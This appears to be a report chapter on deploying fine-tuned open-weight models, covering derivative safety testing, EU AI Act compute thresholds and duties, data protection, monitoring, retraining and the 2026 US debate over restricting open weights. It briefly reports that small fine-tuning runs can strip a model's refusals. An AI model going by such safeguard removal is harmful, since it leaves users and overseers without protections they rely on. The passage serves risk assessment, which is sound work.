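An organisation that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model should test its safety, whatever the model's card says about it. Aegis-SFT-DPO, a derivative of Llama 3.2 1B, was trained on NVIDIA's content-safety data, according to its card, yet it scored 14.2 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned original. Vikhr, another derivative, has no safety note on its card and scored 6.2 points higher than the original.

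### When fine-tuning makes an organisation a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Providers must document the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As an indicative threshold, it treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

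By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the number of weights cancels out:

$$6ND_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,(6ND_{\text{original}}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3}D_{\text{original}}$$

An organisation can therefore compare the number of training tokens. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 3.3 trillion. A LoRA run with 10,000 examples of 500 tokens and three passes processes 15 million tokens, about 1/220,000 of the threshold. LoRA also uses fewer operations per token, which widens the gap further.

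If an organisation cannot find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for most models, and a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

| Training run | Operations | How far below 3.3 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples, three passes, 8 billion weights | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 46,000 times |
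| 10 billion tokens of a new language, 8 billion weights | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 69 times |
| 25 billion tokens, 14 billion weights, as in *AfriqueLLM* | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 16 times |

Even a large language project is well under the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, but adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

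The amount of computing used to adapt a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. In an experiment by Guo, Chen and colleagues, training on 100 ordinary examples undid most of Llama 3.1's refusals and used a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The threshold spares small organisations paperwork, but being below it is no evidence that a model is safe.

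An organisation that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and data. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence, it would be exempt from most of the documentation, but would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The exemption would not apply if the licence forbade commercial use. It probably would not apply to a guardianship licence like Te Hiku Media's either, because that limits what people may use the model for.

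### Duties for the finished service

A charity that is not the provider of a model can still be the provider of an AI system it builds around that model, such as a chatbot. A system provider's duties depend on what the system does, not on how much training went into it. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of these duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the current dates.

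| From | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | A maternal health chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Mark generated text in a form that software can detect | A tool that writes public information leaflets |
| 2 December 2027 | Meet the full requirements for listed high-risk uses | A tool that marks exams |
| 2 August 2028 | Meet them for AI safety components in regulated products | Part of a medical device |

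The Act also requires newsrooms and public bodies to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The list of high-risk uses includes education, and Euronews (2025) gives the example of evaluating school exams. The list also covers emergency patient triage, so a European helpline that used a model to rank urgent messages would need legal advice well before December 2027. A tool that gives patients individual medical advice may also count as a medical device.

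How an organisation describes its system can decide which rules apply. Under draft guidance the Commission published in May 2026, a system sold as suitable for many purposes counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. An exemption for preparatory work could cover a tool that finds the relevant passage in a pupil's essay for a teacher, but it would not cover one that recommends a mark, even if the teacher makes the final decision.

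Data-protection law applies separately, whatever the size of the training run. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the messages an organisation trains on, the logs of its live service and possibly the weights themselves, if the model can reproduce someone's details. The organisation needs a legal basis for each use, and health records need extra protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A clinic could therefore use ethnicity or health data to check whether its model treats patients unequally, but only where this is strictly necessary and with safeguards. A second package, which would change the GDPR itself, was still going through the legislative process in July, after disagreement among governments delayed a vote (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

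Elsewhere, open weights may not change an organisation's obligations. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones.

### Watching a live model

A log lets staff work out why the model gave a bad answer. For each request, it should record the time and the versions of the model, prompt and documents, along with any guard model's decision and any correction by staff. The message text is the most sensitive part, so the organisation can store it separately, let only a few people read it and delete it after a fixed period while keeping aggregate counts.

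Some faults are visible in the counts alone. Response times would have revealed PROMPTS' slowdown in Ghana, and a sudden fall in the share of messages marked urgent may mean that an update has broken the model. Staff can find other faults only by reading messages. Suppose a sorting model misses five urgent messages among every 907 it leaves unflagged. If staff read 100 random unflagged messages a week, they have about a 42% chance of finding at least one missed message. They would need to read about 540 a week for a 95% chance. A service that cannot read that many should not rely on the model to decide which messages people never read.

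Users notice problems that staff miss, so they need an easy way to report a bad answer, such as replying with one word. In a health service, someone should read these reports every day. The quickest fix is often to correct a document, add a fixed reply or send that kind of question to a person. Staff can then add the case and a few variations to the test set. The original wording can go into the training data only if the test uses different wording.

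### Testing again after a change

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Starting model, training data or training settings | Everything, in every language |
| Standing instructions or chat template | The task, harmful requests and harmless requests |
| Quantisation, hosting company or software that runs the model | A shorter set of all three |
| Documents used in retrieval | Questions that depend on those documents |
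| Nothing for three months | Recent real cases |

The old safety results do not carry over to a new starting model, because fine-tuning on the same data affects different models differently. The last row is necessary because users change even if the model stays the same. For example, a new vaccine campaign can bring questions that were not in the original test.

### Retraining or moving to a newer model

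Retraining is worthwhile when the model keeps making the same kind of mistake and neither a better prompt nor a new document corrects it. The organisation should start again from the original model so that damage from repeated adaptations doesn't accumulate.

Before retraining, the organisation should also try the current generation of models. It should compare the fine-tuned model in service, a newer model with a good prompt, and the newer model fine-tuned on the same data. If the newer model does as well with the prompt as with fine-tuning, the organisation can stop fine-tuning. After a switch, it should keep the old version available for some weeks so that staff can go back to it within minutes.

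In Europe, a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the new legal requirements until its design changes significantly. Replacing its model might count as such a change. Mayer Brown warns that the legal position of public authorities is less clear.

Hosting a model usually costs less than paying people to look after it. In the first-year budget given earlier, technical upkeep cost more than twice as much as the chip. Running two models side by side for a month during a switch adds about $390 if each needs its own chip. Mozilla's survey suggests that the labour of upkeep drives developers away from open models. Those who had given up on open models complained more about operating them than current users did, but mentioned cost and compliance about as often.

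Paying a company to host an open model reduces the work but leaves the organisation exposed to price rises. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one. An organisation that has a copy of its fine-tuned weights can move them to another host.

### The safety case for restricting open weights

An adapting organisation also depends on governments to keep allowing the release of open weights, which became a political issue in the United States in 2026. The launch of Kimi K3 in July prompted officials to reconsider limits on Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, lists the options as restrictions on government purchasing, security warnings and a trade blacklist that would require a licence to use the technology.

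These proposals were mostly about China and cybersecurity. The broader safety argument applies to open weights from any country and rests on the fact that release is permanent. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can switch the model off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. A developer cannot switch off copies that other people have already downloaded.

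A developer also cannot make anyone keep its safeguards. People can deliberately remove refusals with cheap fine-tuning, and well-meaning organisations can weaken them by accident. Dangerous abilities may also become available to everyone soon after they appear in closed models, since Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind. If a closed model could help an amateur build a weapon, governments might have only that long before an open model with the same ability was on thousands of computers.

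This argument is strong for the most capable models but much weaker for a two-billion-weight model that sorts messages, because such a model adds little to what a criminal can already do.

### The case for keeping them open

Thirty-two companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Mozilla, published a letter on 24 July 2026 asking American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

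*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the signatories favour open weights because they let organisations control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories also say that open weights let many independent researchers look for flaws and give defenders tools as capable as those attackers use. They argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

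The signatories concede the central fact in the safety case, that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, and dispute only that prohibition is the right response. Their point about defenders is weaker than it seems, because a developer could give vetted defenders early access without publishing the weights. Their point about data is harder to answer, because a hospital that may not send records to an outside company can't replace a model it runs itself with a closed one.

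The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) also supports more American open models, for the sake of local control and lower costs. Espinel (2026), who heads the Business Software Alliance, argues that organisations should be able to choose between open and closed models, and her group pressed lawmakers on this again in December. Many of these supporters have a commercial interest. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to host them.

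### What the dispute means for small organisations

Washington considered but rejected a ban, according to Mozilla's September report. Congress then advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By December, lawmakers were considering three more bills that would let the government block dangerous models from any country. One of these, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Approval before release is the only kind of control that can work reliably for open weights.

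A rule limited to the most powerful models would hardly affect most public-interest projects directly. Training Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-eighteenth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk, and most of the projects described earlier use models of similar size or smaller. These projects could still lose out indirectly, because developers train some small models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, to imitate larger ones.

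A rule based on a model's country of origin would do more harm. Sunbird built Sunflower on Alibaba's Qwen, and the best results in *AfriqueLLM* also came from Qwen models. Replacing the starting model would mean training and testing again, and perhaps accepting worse results in some languages. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. But a charity or school with auditors and public funding would still have to obey the ban, even if anonymous users could ignore it.
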